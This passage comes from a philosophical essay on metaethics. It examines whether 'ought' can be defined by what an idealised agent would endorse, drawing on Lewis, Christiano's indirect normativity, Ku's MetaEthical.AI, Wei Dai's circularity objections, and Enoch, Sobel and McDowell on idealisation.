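- At the computational level, we say what the device works out and why that is the right thing to work out. A cash register adds prices. Addition suits a shop because, for example, the total doesn't depend on the order in which you put things on the counter.
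- At the algorithmic level, we say how the device represents numbers and what steps it follows. It might use decimal digits, start with the pennies and carry the one.
- At the level of implementation, we say what physically carries out the steps, such as metal wheels or a silicon chip.

Suppose Alex's brother loses his job and asks her to help him hide it from their parents, and she decides she ought not to. The implementation level describes her neurons. At the algorithmic level, perhaps she remembered a rule against lying, looked for exceptions and found none. The computational level describes what this reasoning is for. She might be looking for something she could defend to everyone involved, or just for a way to stay out of trouble.

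Muehlhauser's phrase "cognitive algorithms" suggests the algorithmic level, but an empathic metaethicist also needs the computational level to recognise mistakes. If a cash register adds 2 and 2 and displays 5, its wheels explain the 5 as well as they would have explained a 4. The 5 is an error only because the register's job is to add. We can ask the manufacturer what a cash register is for, but nobody designed Alex, and her evolutionary history is a poor guide to her goals. If a sense of fairness spread because it helped our ancestors have more children, it doesn't follow that Alex is trying to have children when she cuts a cake into equal slices.

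### Lewis's radical interpretation

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and asked how these facts determine what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis wasn't asking how we could find this out in practice, since he gave the interpreter all the physical facts for free. He was looking for the rule that turns them into a description of a mind, and he proposed six constraints on it:

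- **Charity.** We should give Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, considering his evidence and upbringing. In effect, these are the ones we think we would have had if we had lived his life.
- **Rationalisation.** His beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness.** We should interpret his language so that he usually tries to say what he believes to be true.
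- **Generativity.** The meanings of his sentences should follow from a limited set of reasonably simple rules.
- **Manifestation.** His beliefs, as he would put them in his own language, should normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- **The triangle.** His beliefs and desires should come out the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Suppose Karl gets up at night and drinks a glass of water. Rationalisation allows us to say either that he wants to quench his thirst and thinks water will do it, or that he wants to die and thinks the water is poisoned, because both would give him an equally good reason to drink. Charity favours the first interpretation if nothing in Karl's life would have led him to want to die or to think the water was poisoned. It is harder to tell whether the six constraints together leave only one interpretation.

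Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, using charity and rationalisation, and then infer from them what his words mean. This order suits Alex's case well, because we could learn a lot about what she wants before settling what she means by "right".

However, charity requires the interpreter to have an opinion about what Karl ought to want. If Karl had an ordinary upbringing but seems not to care about strangers, a charitable interpreter will look for some hidden concern for them. The interpreter may be right, or he may be attributing his own values to Karl, as a careless simulator does. An empathic metaethicist could avoid some of this projection by being charitable about Alex's logic and beliefs but not her desires, but he would then have less help in choosing between interpretations.

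Lewis's scheme also has no separate place for norms, which can differ from what someone feels driven to do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), used Stanley Milgram's experiments to show the difference. Milgram's participants thought they were giving another person painful electric shocks, and many continued, in obvious distress, because the experimenter told them to. Gibbard thought they accepted a norm against hurting people but were "in the grip" of norms about being cooperative. Someone decoding a participant's brain during the experiment would have to know which norm counted as the participant's view of what he ought to do. Gibbard suggested, roughly, that we accept the norms we would stand by in free discussion with other people.

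### From a word to a process, and back to an answer

Even if we had labelled every belief, desire and norm in Alex's head, we would still have to work out which ones her word "ought" is about. Before she says "I ought to tell them the truth", she might remember a rule she learned at school, picture her parents' faces and feel guilty. She might also be hungry. All of these could affect what she says, but presumably she isn't reporting her hunger. Similarly, the height of the mercury in a thermometer depends partly on the width of the tube, but the thermometer measures temperature.

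We could tell Alex what influenced her judgements and see which ones she takes back. She would probably reconsider a harsh judgement of her brother if she found out that she had made it because she had skipped lunch, whereas she might say she had a good reason if it was because he had lied to their parents before. But she could be wrong about what counts as a good reason, so we can't finish decoding her reasoning without also choosing an idealisation.

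If the decoding succeeds and shows that "right", when Alex says it, stands for something as huge and complicated as Yudkowsky expects, the full description won't help her decide what to do about her brother. She needs a verdict on actions she can recognise, such as refusing to lie but giving him a week to tell their parents himself. She would probably want reasons too, because without them she couldn't tell if something had gone wrong in the process.

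### Christiano's person with a computer

Christiano avoided most of this work by letting the person do it herself. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, took the name from Nick Bostrom. *Indirect normativity*, a reference page on the subject, explains it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of stating them directly. His definition works roughly like this:

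1. Record a lot of data about a person, including images of her brain at work.
2. Define a mathematical model of her as whatever a brute-force search through possible models would find to explain the data.
3. Describe a hypothetical setting in which this model has a computer of practically unlimited power and as long as she likes to think.
4. Define U as whatever she eventually produces, and give the AI the goal of making U as large as possible.

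In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the LessWrong discussion of the proposal, Christiano explained that the person being modelled wouldn't have to produce a list of values. She could instead specify a calculation that returns a single number, which the AI would try to control. For instance, she might write a program that scores how well things are going in the real world.

U is exactly defined even if nobody carries out any of the steps after the recording. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post about the proposal, compares this to letting n be the number of primes less than 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. Only one number fits this description, though no one will ever count up to it. We still know, for example, that n is less than half of that limit, because no even number except 2 is prime. Christiano thought that an AI could similarly form sensible beliefs about U without calculating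 it. If we can tell that U would probably be low in a world where the AI tortured people, an AI that reasons as well as we do should be able to tell this too.

The proposal doesn't require anybody to say which of the person's brain states are beliefs or what she means by "ought". The model of her already contains whatever she uses to think about such questions, and the modelled person can work on them for centuries. The proposal is therefore unusually neutral about metaethics. She might discover irreducible truths about reasons, if Parfit was right that they exist, and if they don't, she can decide what she cares about most. But the result depends on her thinking going well, and readers of the proposal gave several reasons why it might not.

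One reader imagined kidnapping somebody, putting him in a box and telling him to spend his life answering an obvious question, such as whether to cure a man of cancer. After ten years he might be mentally ill and might give the wrong answer out of spite. A faithful simulation of him would do the same. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would probably begin by making herself a very pleasant place to live, and could create other people to work with.

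This reply leads to more problems. Her first choices about her surroundings will affect later ones, so two copies of her who began slightly differently might end up with very different values. She could also create an attractive companion and keep putting off the work. Another reader pointed out that she would have to run a society of simulated people while preventing both their values and hers from drifting, which seemed "far too hard for one person". Christiano raised the further difficulty that she would soon realise she was in a hypothetical situation, which might change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

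The most technical objection in the discussion uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer can easily make from a file but can't practically turn back into it. If the definition of U included only a hash of the brain data, along with an instruction to search for the data that produced it, the definition would still pick out the same person and therefore the same U. But an AI that had only this definition couldn't learn anything about her from it, so it couldn't work out that she would object to torture.

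The objection shows that an exact definition can still be useless in practice. Our belief that U would condemn torture comes from what we already know about people, not from studying the formula. Christiano hoped an AI would realise it could learn about U by watching people or asking them. That seems reasonable for torture, which nearly everyone opposes. It would help much less with Alex's hardest questions, because she doesn't know the answers and nobody else can tell us what she would conclude after centuries of thought.

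Approximating the answer isn't straightforward either. *My plan for solving value loading is*, another LessWrong discussion, includes the objection that predicting a very long deliberation exactly may take too much computing, and that it is hard to specify what would count as a valid approximation. An estimate of n can be slightly wrong without causing trouble, but it isn't clear what it would mean to be slightly wrong about whether Alex would eventually approve of breaking a promise.

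Christiano claims only that the formalisation was, as far as he knows, the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He doesn't regard it as an adequate way to control an AI. He later considered leaving even more for others to work out, writing in *Indirect decision theory* that he wasn't yet convinced that we can't delegate decision theory to an AI. With that approach, we wouldn't have to settle how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem before handing the question over.

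### Ku's decision algorithm

Ku wanted to understand the reasoning instead of copying the person who does it. She set out her approach in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019). Metasemantics is the study of what gives words and thoughts their meanings. She assumed unlimited computing power and a complete model of causes and effects in the world, including in adults' brains. She then wrote the theory as a program, in a little-known language that works with mathematical sets, because she thought code would expose any vagueness.

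Later that year, in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku outlined the steps in English. The first is to find a person's decision algorithm, a description of how her beliefs and preferences lead to her choices. We need a translation, f, from brain states to states of the algorithm. If s is a brain state, B(s) is the brain state that follows it, and D gives the algorithm's next state, the translation should satisfy:

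f(B(s)) = D(f(s))

Suppose Karl sees that it is raining. We can let his brain run for a moment and then translate its new state, perhaps into an intention to take an umbrella. Or we can first translate its current state into a belief that it is raining and a wish to stay dry, and then apply the algorithm's rules. If both methods always give the same result, his brain implements the algorithm.

This test is too easy to pass on its own. An algorithm with a single state that never changes would pass it for any brain, because we could translate everything into that state. Ku therefore added that the algorithm should explain as much as possible while describing the brain's behaviour much more briefly than a full physical account would. It should also be rational, with consistent probabilities and choices that serve its preferences. These rationality conditions serve much the same purpose as Lewis's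 rationalisation. The outline doesn't tell the interpreter to give people the desires he thinks they ought to have, so he has less opportunity to attribute his own desires to them.

The algorithm includes higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to value or how to decide. For example, Alex might want her judgements of people not to depend on whether she likes them. Ku defined a person's rational values as those she would reach if she made better decisions by the standards these preferences set, without unrelated distortions. Becoming stricter with her friends would count as an improvement if Alex did it because she noticed that she excuses them for things she condemns in strangers, but as a distortion if she did it because a friend had just insulted her.

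Ku first tried to extract these higher-order standards from the brain and apply them directly, but she came to think that brains are too messy for this. Her 2019 version simulates every way the person might develop, then combines the values of these future selves. It gives a future self more weight if that self satisfied the original person's standards well, remained recognisably the same agent and was likely to come about.

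The last step combines different people's values. Alex wants her brother to be happy, and her brother wants himself to be happy, so a program has to work out that both wishes are about the same man. Ku translates each person's values into events in the world and then looks for a compromise between them.

A reader of the outline noticed that ranking outcomes isn't enough to do this. Suppose you would rather go to a concert than to the cinema, and to the cinema than stay at home. That ranking doesn't tell us whether you would give up the cinema for a coin toss between the concert and staying at home. Ku agreed that she would have to rank gambles as well as outcomes. The same reader pointed out that the compromise depends on how we divide the world into outcomes, and she replied that in this version she had assumed we know how.

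Another reader asked how to tell a distortion from a value, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste" and our quirks are much of what makes us who we are. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. This answer is clear and doesn't require a universal standard, which for the most part she didn't believe in. But it only works where people have higher-order standards. If Alex is especially fond of people from her home town and has never thought about whether this is a bias, she may have no relevant standard for Ku's method to find.

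Some people's standards may also protect their mistakes. After *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, a 2021 presentation of the theory, a commenter suggested that competition for status might make many people want to freeze their moral views against further reflection. Ku said such wishes don't matter much unless people endorse them by the standards they use when they reflect. But refusing to reconsider might be one of those standards for a man who thinks doubting his group's teachings is a serious wrong, and her method would then have to respect it.

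The commenter preferred Christiano's approach because it assumes less about metaethics. Ku objected that it copies people's biases along with their reasoning. She said the copies might get stuck in their moral blind spots, or their strange circumstances might slowly drive them insane. She compared attempts to fix these problems to "epicycles trying to correct for garbage input", and thought it would be cleaner to understand how people reason about norms and extrapolate only from that.

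This is a good criticism of Christiano, but it applies to some extent to Ku's own method, which also simulates people in particular circumstances and then corrects for the effects. Her advantage is that she says what the corrections should be. But to apply them, she has to identify the person's higher-order standards, and if she gets these wrong, she will trust the wrong future selves. She also assumes that what we ought to do follows from such standards. She accepts that relying on one theory might make the method brittle, and suggests checking whether our concept of "ought" matches the theory in the program. That check amounts to finding the process we report when we say "ought", which neither she nor Christiano has shown how to do.

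Another commenter raised a deeper worry about labelling brain states. We can't tell whether a simple thermostat is set up to warm or cool a room until we know whether its switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, perhaps we can't tell what Alex wants by looking only inside her head. Ku replied that people, unlike simple devices, can think of something outside them as the cause of certain experiences. On her view, the description is in the head even though the world determines what fits it. She gave the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which might apply to the same animals but still differ in meaning.

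The commenter agreed with much of this, but asked who should find the explanation better. A being that could predict every particle in Alex's brain would not need to describe her in terms of beliefs or desires. The commenter would want to tell such a being to model him by his own standards for what counts as a belief or a desire. Ku could reply that a short description of a brain is short whether or not anyone needs it. But Alex might still care about something that a slightly shorter description leaves out.

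Ku said that the only part of the program no computer could run, even in principle, was finding the length of the shortest program that produces some given data. This length is the standard measure of how far data can be compressed, and she thought a finite approximation could replace it. The other parts might take a "super-duper exponentially exponential" amount of computing. She estimated that about 42% of the procedures had an automated test, mostly the easier ones. The program therefore states a philosophical theory precisely, but it isn't evidence that the theory gives sensible answers about real people.

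### A chatbot that prints "murder is wrong"

Wei Dai's objection about the chatbot Eliza is a problem for any attempt to find what makes a moral sentence true by studying the process that produced it. Eliza's process might be just a rule to print "murder is wrong" whenever someone types "murder".

Lewis's and Ku's constraints can explain why we shouldn't credit Eliza with a moral belief. The belief wouldn't help us predict anything else the program does. It never refuses to help with a murder or infers that poisoning people is wrong, and the rule about the word "murder" is a shorter and better explanation of what it prints. Alex's judgements, by contrast, affect what she plans, whom she blames and what she feels guilty about, which is good evidence that they express some attitude. A few may still be more like Eliza's, such as a proverb she repeats because her grandmother used to say it.

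But an attitude doesn't have to be a belief. The command "Don't lie to them!" also affects what people do and whom they blame, yet it is neither true nor false. An analysis of Alex's brain might show that her moral judgements work much more like commands than like reports. Muehlhauser was right to call this an open research question, but leaving it open weakens his argument that "ought" must either refer to something in mathematics or physics or fail to refer. Someone who says "Don't lie to them!" isn't trying to state a fact, so the command doesn't fail to refer to one.

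### What could a noncognitivist accept?

Noncognitivists could accept much of Muehlhauser's project, although he wasn't writing for them. Gibbard, for example, thought that when we call an act wrong, we express our acceptance of certain norms. Which norms Alex accepts is an ordinary question about her psychology, so Gibbard could agree that we might answer it by decoding or simulating her brain.

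A noncognitivist can also accept that many moral attitudes need correcting. If Alex disapproves of a restaurant because she has heard that it underpays its waiters, and it actually pays them well, she has a reason to stop disapproving even if disapproval can't be true or false. A noncognitivist will find it harder to accept a neutral list of improvements, because to call a change in somebody's attitudes an improvement is already to approve of it. Simon Blackburn, who has tried to show how noncognitivists can speak of moral truth, suggested in *Spreading the Word* (1984) that a moral attitude is true if it belongs to the best possible set of attitudes, the set we would reach by taking every opportunity to improve. This resembles idealisation, but on his view we have to use the attitudes we already have to judge what would be an improvement, so choosing an idealisation is partly a moral decision.

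A noncognitivist would reject the claim that "ought" means what an idealised self would endorse, because he thinks "ought" doesn't describe anyone's psychology. He could still hold, as his own moral view, that Alex ought to do what her idealised self would endorse. He probably wouldn't say this about everybody. If a torturer's idealised self would still endorse torture, a noncognitivist who opposes torture can say that the torturer ought to stop.

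The hardest part for a noncognitivist is turning the result into an answer for Alex. Suppose a simulation shows that, if she knew more and had longer to think, she would accept a norm that forbids lying to her parents for her brother. This is a prediction about her, and on Gibbard's view she hasn't concluded that she ought to refuse until she accepts the norm herself. She might accept it because she trusts her better-informed self, as she might trust a wise friend's advice. Or she might ask what her better-informed self had noticed, and then decide for herself.

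## Is it circular to define "ought" by what an idealised agent would conclude?

When Alex's better-informed self considers whether to help hide her brother's job loss, she has to think about something, perhaps how their parents would feel if they found out. But suppose that when Alex says "right", she means "what my idealised self would judge to be right". Her idealised self presumably uses the word the same way, so when she asks whether the lie is right, she is asking what she herself is about to decide, which gives her nothing to base a decision on.

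Critics call such definitions circular for different reasons. Some say the definition leaves the ideal agent with no question to answer. Others say it reverses the order of explanation, since a good judge approves of acts because they are right, rather than making them right by approving of them. Others suspect that nobody can describe an ideal agent without using words like "ought". These complaints weaken different parts of the case for empathic metaethics.

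### Bob and the glass of water

Will Sawin made the first complaint in 2011, using the word "water" as an example. Suppose Bob sometimes mistakes other clear liquids for water, but with all the facts and plenty of time he would call something water exactly when it was water. "Whatever Bob would call water under ideal conditions" then applies to the same things as "water", but it can't be the definition Bob uses. To decide whether a glass contains water, he would have to work out what ideal Bob would call it, and ideal Bob, using the same definition, would have to work that out too, so neither would ever examine the liquid.

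Wei Dai (2011), in *Another Argument Against Eliezer's Meta-Ethics*, aimed a similar argument at Yudkowsky, who held that "right" refers to properties of a certain computation, roughly an idealised version of himself. Does the idealised Yudkowsky use the word "right", and if so, what does he mean by it? Wei Dai considered three answers and found none of them satisfactory:

- He doesn't use the word. But it is hard to imagine someone thinking through moral questions without any moral words.
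- He uses it in the same sense as the real Yudkowsky. But then he will notice that "Yudkowsky should save this person" is true if he thinks it is true.
- He uses it in a different sense. But then the real Yudkowsky, knowing this, should conclude that he was wrong about what the word means.

A small example shows the problem with the second answer. Suppose Alex can tell her parents the truth or lie to them, and we adopt the rule that an act is right if and only if the ideal agent judges it right. There are four possibilities: both acts are right, only telling the truth is right, only lying is right, or neither is right. How many of these fit the rule depends on how the ideal agent reaches her judgments.

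| How the ideal agent judges | What the rule then amounts to | Sortings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| She calls an act right exactly when the rule makes it right | An act is right exactly when it is right | All four |
| She calls an act right exactly when the rule does not make it right | An act is right exactly when it is not right | None |
| She calls an act right exactly when it is honest | An act is right exactly when it is honest | One: the truth is right and the lie is not |

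Only the honest agent gives Alex an answer. That answer rests entirely on her reasons, so Alex could have reached it without her by asking which act was honest.

It might seem that a mixture would be better, with an agent who partly follows her own grounds and partly defers to the rule. Suppose she gives each act a score, x. The rule says that the act's true score is whatever she finally gives it. She gives this a weight of w, and gives the rest of the weight to the score g that honesty alone would produce:

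x = w·x + (1 − w)·g

If w is less than 1, the only solution is x = g. For example, if honesty alone would give telling the truth 8 out of 10, and she gives the rule nine tenths of the weight, then x = 0.9x + 0.8, and x is still 8. If w is 1, any score is a solution. So deferring to the rule either doesn't change the score or leaves it undetermined.

Wei Dai compared the problem to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a sufficiently powerful formal system can prove that a statement is true if the system can prove it, then the system can also prove the statement. An ideal agent who reasoned like such a system, and accepted that moral claims are true exactly when it can prove them, could prove both that Yudkowsky should save the person and that he shouldn't. People don't reason like formal systems, so the comparison points to a possible problem more than it predicts what an idealised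 person would conclude.

### How the readers answered Wei Dai

ArisKatsaris, a reader of Wei Dai's post, thought that its argument must prove too much. An idealised Aris would know the exact height of Everest, which the real one doesn't, and nobody concludes that the two mean different things by "height". Wei Dai replied that his argument doesn't apply to Everest. This seems right, because "the height of Everest" doesn't mean "whatever I would conclude about Everest", so the idealised Aris can measure the mountain. The problem arises only for words that we define by somebody's verdict.

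Another reader, jimrandomh, saw no harmful circle in the moral case either. He described the idealised self as a function that takes in a statement and returns a goodness score. When this self evaluates an act, the thought "this act is right" only reports the result. If the self needs to know whether some other act is right, it runs a second evaluation and uses the answer. Programmers often write procedures like this, and they work as long as every chain of evaluations ends. To judge the lie, for instance, Alex's idealised self might first judge whether breaking a promise to her brother would be right, and settle that by considering how much it would hurt him.

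Wei Dai thought this might be the most promising answer. But the chain ends only because the last judgement is about something other than her own verdict, such as how much her brother would be hurt. Wei Dai also asked what "right" would mean to such a function when considering whether we should maximise average or total happiness. That dispute is about how to assign scores in the first place. If "right" means only "what I am eventually going to output", either theory would be right if the function adopted it, which is no reason to adopt either.

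A reader called Dorikka suggested that the idealised self means something slightly different by "right", namely what an even more idealised self would conclude. That self would defer to a third, and so on. This replaces the circle with a regress in which no self judges the case directly.

Several readers preferred the answer Wei Dai had found implausible, that the idealised self doesn't use moral words at all. One of them, TheOtherDave, expected his own idealised self to talk about the likely consequences of actions and the features by which he ranks them. Another, cousin_it, brought up Yudkowsky's fictional pebblesorters, who want every heap to contain a prime number of pebbles. Their word for a correct heap may feel mysterious to them, but the procedure behind their preferences only has to count pebbles.

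This is probably the best way to avoid the circle. "Right" can refer to the output of a process without circularity if the process doesn't itself use the word. But Alex would want her idealised self to listen to moral arguments, which are full of moral words. Wei Dai doubted that Yudkowsky would like the results of deleting the parts of his own mind that deal with those words.

Full information makes the problem worse. Firth limited his ideal observer's knowledge to non-moral facts, but how the observer will react is itself a non-moral fact about his psychology. If Firth's definition is correct, an observer who knows how he will react to an act can already tell whether it is right. In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* (2015; abstract on PhilArchive), Derek Baker argues that, with some provisos, you can't rationally deliberate about whether to do something while predicting that you will do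 it. He concludes that an omniscient agent could never deliberate, so theories that explain our reasons by the choices of a perfectly rational, omniscient agent must fail. An advisor who knows only the facts that bear on Alex's problem might escape this argument, since she needn't know in advance what she will say.

The water argument undermines the meaning claim, because a person who uses "right" to think about what to do can't be using it to mean "whatever I end up thinking". It doesn't undermine the extension claim, since Sawin's Bob would still be right about every glass, and Alex's idealised self might be right about every act.

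### Why the judge approves

In Plato's dialogue, Euthyphro proposes that the pious is what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. If they love it because it is pious, their love doesn't explain what piety is. If it is pious because they love it, they seem to have no reason for loving it that relates to piety. Even if Alex's idealised self has independent grounds and avoids Sawin's regress, we can still ask whether she approves of telling the truth because it is right, or whether it is right because she approves.

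A possible middle position is that she might approve of telling the truth because it respects her parents, while respecting them might be right only because people like Alex care about such things. Something like this is plausible for matters of taste. A flavour of ice cream is good for you to eat because you like it, rather than the other way round. It sounds much less plausible that lying is wrong because we dislike it.

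Wei Dai used a mathematical example to separate finding an answer from defining it. If you wanted to know the trillionth digit of pi, you could extrapolate what a person would answer if she had enough time and paper to work it out. This would be a sensible way to find the digit, but her answer wouldn't define it, because a copying mistake would change her answer without changing the digit. She also couldn't do the calculation if her only definition of pi were "the number whose digits I will write down".

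Moral questions could be like this. In the discussion of his post, Wei Dai compared "right" with "true" as mathematicians use it. We have rules of thumb for telling which mathematical statements are true, but we seem to mean something more by "true" than passing those rules, although we aren't sure what. He argued that we can't identify rightness with our methods of judging it just because we have failed to find anything else it could be. He didn't claim that "right" must also refer to something independent of human beings.

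### Enoch's watch

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, turned the point about direction into a challenge. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to change your watch's flat battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't make it less accurate. Similarly, we have an obvious reason to give Alex more facts and a calmer mood if her judgement tracks facts that don't depend on it. If her judgement creates the facts about what she ought to do, it is hard to see what was wrong with the judgement she started with.

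Someone who thinks that our attitudes create values therefore faces a dilemma. He can easily explain why he starts from the attitudes people have, but then whatever they want is good for them, including the glass of bleach. If he idealises their attitudes, he gets better answers, but that explanation no longer applies.

Enoch considered several other ways to motivate idealising. The simplest is that it gives the right answers. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, gives a version of this reason. If an act is wrong for you just because you disapprove of it, you can never be mistaken, so reflection is pointless and moral progress impossible. This is a strong objection to using people's actual attitudes, but it doesn't settle which idealisation to use instead. Enoch also thought a theory needs something in its favour besides its results, since in principle many theories could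 deliver the same ones.

Lewis had pointed out that people already idealise in everyday life. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replied that ordinary people do this because they assume there is a fact about value to discover, even if they are wrong about that. He allowed that a philosopher could avoid this objection by saying that our ordinary idea of value is confused and offering idealised attitudes as the best available replacement.

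This response is harder for the Empathic Metaethicist to use, because he promised to find out what Alex already meant. If she was assuming that there is an independent fact about what she should do, a replacement might still be useful to her, but it isn't what she asked for, and he would have to argue that it is close enough.

### Really wanting pineapple

The best-known reply comes from Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, which defends theories of what is good for a person. Sobel agreed that idealising has to track something, but thought this could be a fact about the option, with no facts about value involved. For example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. In Sobel's view, her desire is in a sense for the marriage she falsely imagines, not the one she would get. Another person has no desire for pineapple,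 but would love it if he tried it. We give both of them accurate information so that their desires respond to the real marriage and the real fruit.

He compared this to a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The organisers might clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and change the order. They can do this without knowing her favourite or believing she ought to have a particular one, because they only want her to know what each flavour is like.

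Sobel also doubted that anyone would idealise just to get answers they already believed. Critics often object that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want. If they are right, appealing to such a person would be a poor way to reach a conclusion chosen in advance.

Enoch had assumed that these theories naturally favour the desires a person has now, because their supporters don't want her good to be alien to her. Railton, for example, wanted to avoid any account of a person's good that was "intolerably alienating". Sobel replied that we don't find our informed desires alien. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be odd for a visitor to refuse their advice because it might create new desires.

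This is a convincing answer for pineapple and marriages, provided that someone can fully grasp the options, which Sobel himself questioned in 1994. It is less convincing for Alex, because the usual lists of improvements include more than accurate information about an act. The idea of responding to the real option doesn't obviously explain why she should also be calm, impartial or consistent. Besides, a bully who imagines perfectly how humiliated his victim will feel, and looks forward to it, really wants to humiliate him in Sobel's sense. At most, this shows that the bully would gain something from it. Sobel thought that his argument would extend to theories of reasons for action, but it would take another argument to get from what someone really wants to what is right.

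Enoch wasn't persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey offered another answer in a 2017 paper, which argues that both sides have overlooked the different roles idealisation can play. He thinks the central idea of subjectivism, that a person's good depends on her own attitudes, itself requires us to idealise those attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

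One such difference is between changing somebody's attitudes and finding out what they already are. According to Sobel, Donald Hubin takes the second approach by giving authority only to what people actually want for its own sake. If the woman marries and is miserable, her disappointment is a sign that she never wanted this marriage for its own sake, and perhaps wanted companionship. Hubin's approach fits the Empathic Metaethicist's offer to decode Alex better than any plan to improve her would, and it gives him her present values to track. But it can't correct those values if they are at fault.

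Marko Jurjako (2017) compared reasons with colours. Suppose that to be red is to look red to people. A white wall looks red under a red lamp, but we can still say that it isn't red, because red light is unsuitable for judging colour. Idealising is therefore coherent, since a property can depend on how we respond under suitable conditions. However, choosing daylight as the standard for colours has few consequences, while the choice of conditions for moral judgement may decide whether Alex should lie.

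Peter Königs (2022) argues that nobody has found a satisfactory way to state the assumption many subjectivists start from, that a person's good must "fit" her or "resonate" with her. If he is right, neither present desires nor idealised ones have the initial advantage that their defenders claim for them.

So far, Enoch's challenge seems stronger for what is right than for what is good for someone. If it succeeds, it again threatens the meaning claim, along with any claim that idealised verdicts make acts right. The extension claim could still hold as a claim about reliability, but it would need new support. We trust the extrapolated mathematician because we know that her method produces the digits of pi, and we have no similar proof about Alex. The discovery claim is least affected because it is about what a person values, and Alex's values can be discovered whether or not they are the source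 of what is right.

### Free of error by whose standards?

In the discussion with Wei Dai, jimrandomh admitted that nobody had worked out the exact procedure for extrapolating a person, but said that we have some intuition about what is and isn't allowed. The word "allowed" might already contain a judgement about how one ought to think. So might other common descriptions of ideal agents, such as that they are rational, hear the best arguments or are free of error.

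Philosophers try to avoid circularity by describing a procedure without mentioning its results. If we say that the ideal agent wants whatever is worth wanting, we have assumed what we set out to explain. But we can require only that her preferences be consistent and her picture of her options accurate, which rules out no particular preference in advance. Brandt's repeated exposure to facts, Lewis's full imaginative acquaintance and Railton's skill in reaching goals are attempts to do this. Ku's solution is to take the standards for idealisation from the person's own mind.

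But neutral procedures sometimes give results that nobody wants. The man who pictures his digestion until he no longer wants lunch has followed Brandt's procedure correctly. Adding the condition that the exposure mustn't distort his desires would make the description more attractive but less neutral, because we would need to know which changes are distortions. Without that condition, we may wonder why anyone should obey the description.

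How serious the circularity is depends on the kind of error. We can say that an agent has made a mistake if she thinks bleach is water, or adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, without taking any moral position. But if she cares ten times as much about her brother as about a stranger, we can't say whether she has made a mistake until we know whether such favouritism is justified, which may be what Alex wants to find out.

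Even requiring that the agent has no false beliefs may already assume something about what it ought to desire. Many philosophers who follow Hume say that reason can't criticise what people ultimately want, but also that people's misinformed desires give them no reason to act. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Jay Jian (2020) argues that these ideas conflict, because rejecting misinformed desires relies on a rational principle about what to desire. A defender of the definition could accept this and reply that rules for responding to evidence aren't moral rules. A definition of "right" that uses them is then not strictly circular, but it doesn't help someone who also wants to know how she ought to reason.

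### Accounts that accept the circle

Some philosophers think we shouldn't try to remove every normative word from such definitions. In 1985, John McDowell considered what it is for something to be dangerous, in the sense of being fearful. We have to say that it merits fear, not just that it frightens people, because harmless spiders frighten people too. "Merits" is a normative word, but the account is still informative, because nobody could understand this kind of danger without knowing about fear.

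David Wiggins gave a similar account two years later, in which properties and responses come in pairs, such as being funny and being amused. People sharpen their sense of humour by comparing jokes, and they get better at telling good jokes from bad ones by noticing which of their laughs they would stand by later. On this view, neither the property nor the response comes first, so we can give both answers to Socrates, that we approve of acts because they are good and that we understand goodness only through the approval it merits.

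Michael Smith defines what we have reason to do as what our fully rational selves would want us to do. If "rational" is itself normative, his definition belongs with these accounts, but he did not think that made it empty. It connects reasons with desires and with rational criticism, and it can help someone who understands one side of that connection better than the other. For example, Alex may have no idea whether she ought to lie, yet be quite sure that she shouldn't decide while she is furious with her brother.

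Yifan Sun (2022) argues that this position is unstable. The advantage of saying that morality depends on our responses, he suggests, is that it can explain moral properties without adding anything strange to the world. He argues that such an account cannot include an irreducibly normative component and still make morality depend on our responses in the ordinary sense. McDowell and Wiggins could answer that they never wanted a reduction. Muehlhauser did want one, because he thought that anything "ought" refers to must ultimately belong to mathematics and physics.

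He would also find these accounts hard to use. A computer that has only a recording of Alex's brain can't follow an instruction to simulate her until she is reasoning well, unless someone adds a criterion for reasoning well. This limits the discovery claim, because any idealisation used to separate her values from her mistakes will include a judgement that her brain doesn't supply. The extension claim is safe, but it is barely informative. If being fully rational includes seeing what is right, then a fully rational Alex will see it by definition.

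### Getting the reference right

A defender of the reduction can answer much of this by giving up the claim about meaning. Rightness may be what an idealised agent would endorse, just as water is H₂O, whether or not people have this in mind when they use the word "right".

This deals with Sawin's argument, which was about the definition Bob uses, and explains why the proposal doesn't sound like what we mean. But the comparison with chemistry creates a new difficulty. Both "H₂O" and "whatever Bob would call water under ideal conditions" pick out water, but only the first explains what water is, including why it boils when it does and why salt dissolves in it. The second is true of water because Bob is good at recognising it.

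If someone asks why it is wrong to torment a cat, "because it hurts the cat" is a better explanation than "because an improved version of me would object". This suggests that Alex's idealised self is more like Bob, and that the equivalent of H₂O is whatever she is responding to when she endorses something. A subjectivist will say that the cat's pain matters morally only because people like us would object to it on reflection. That brings back Socrates' question, which matching the reference doesn't answer.

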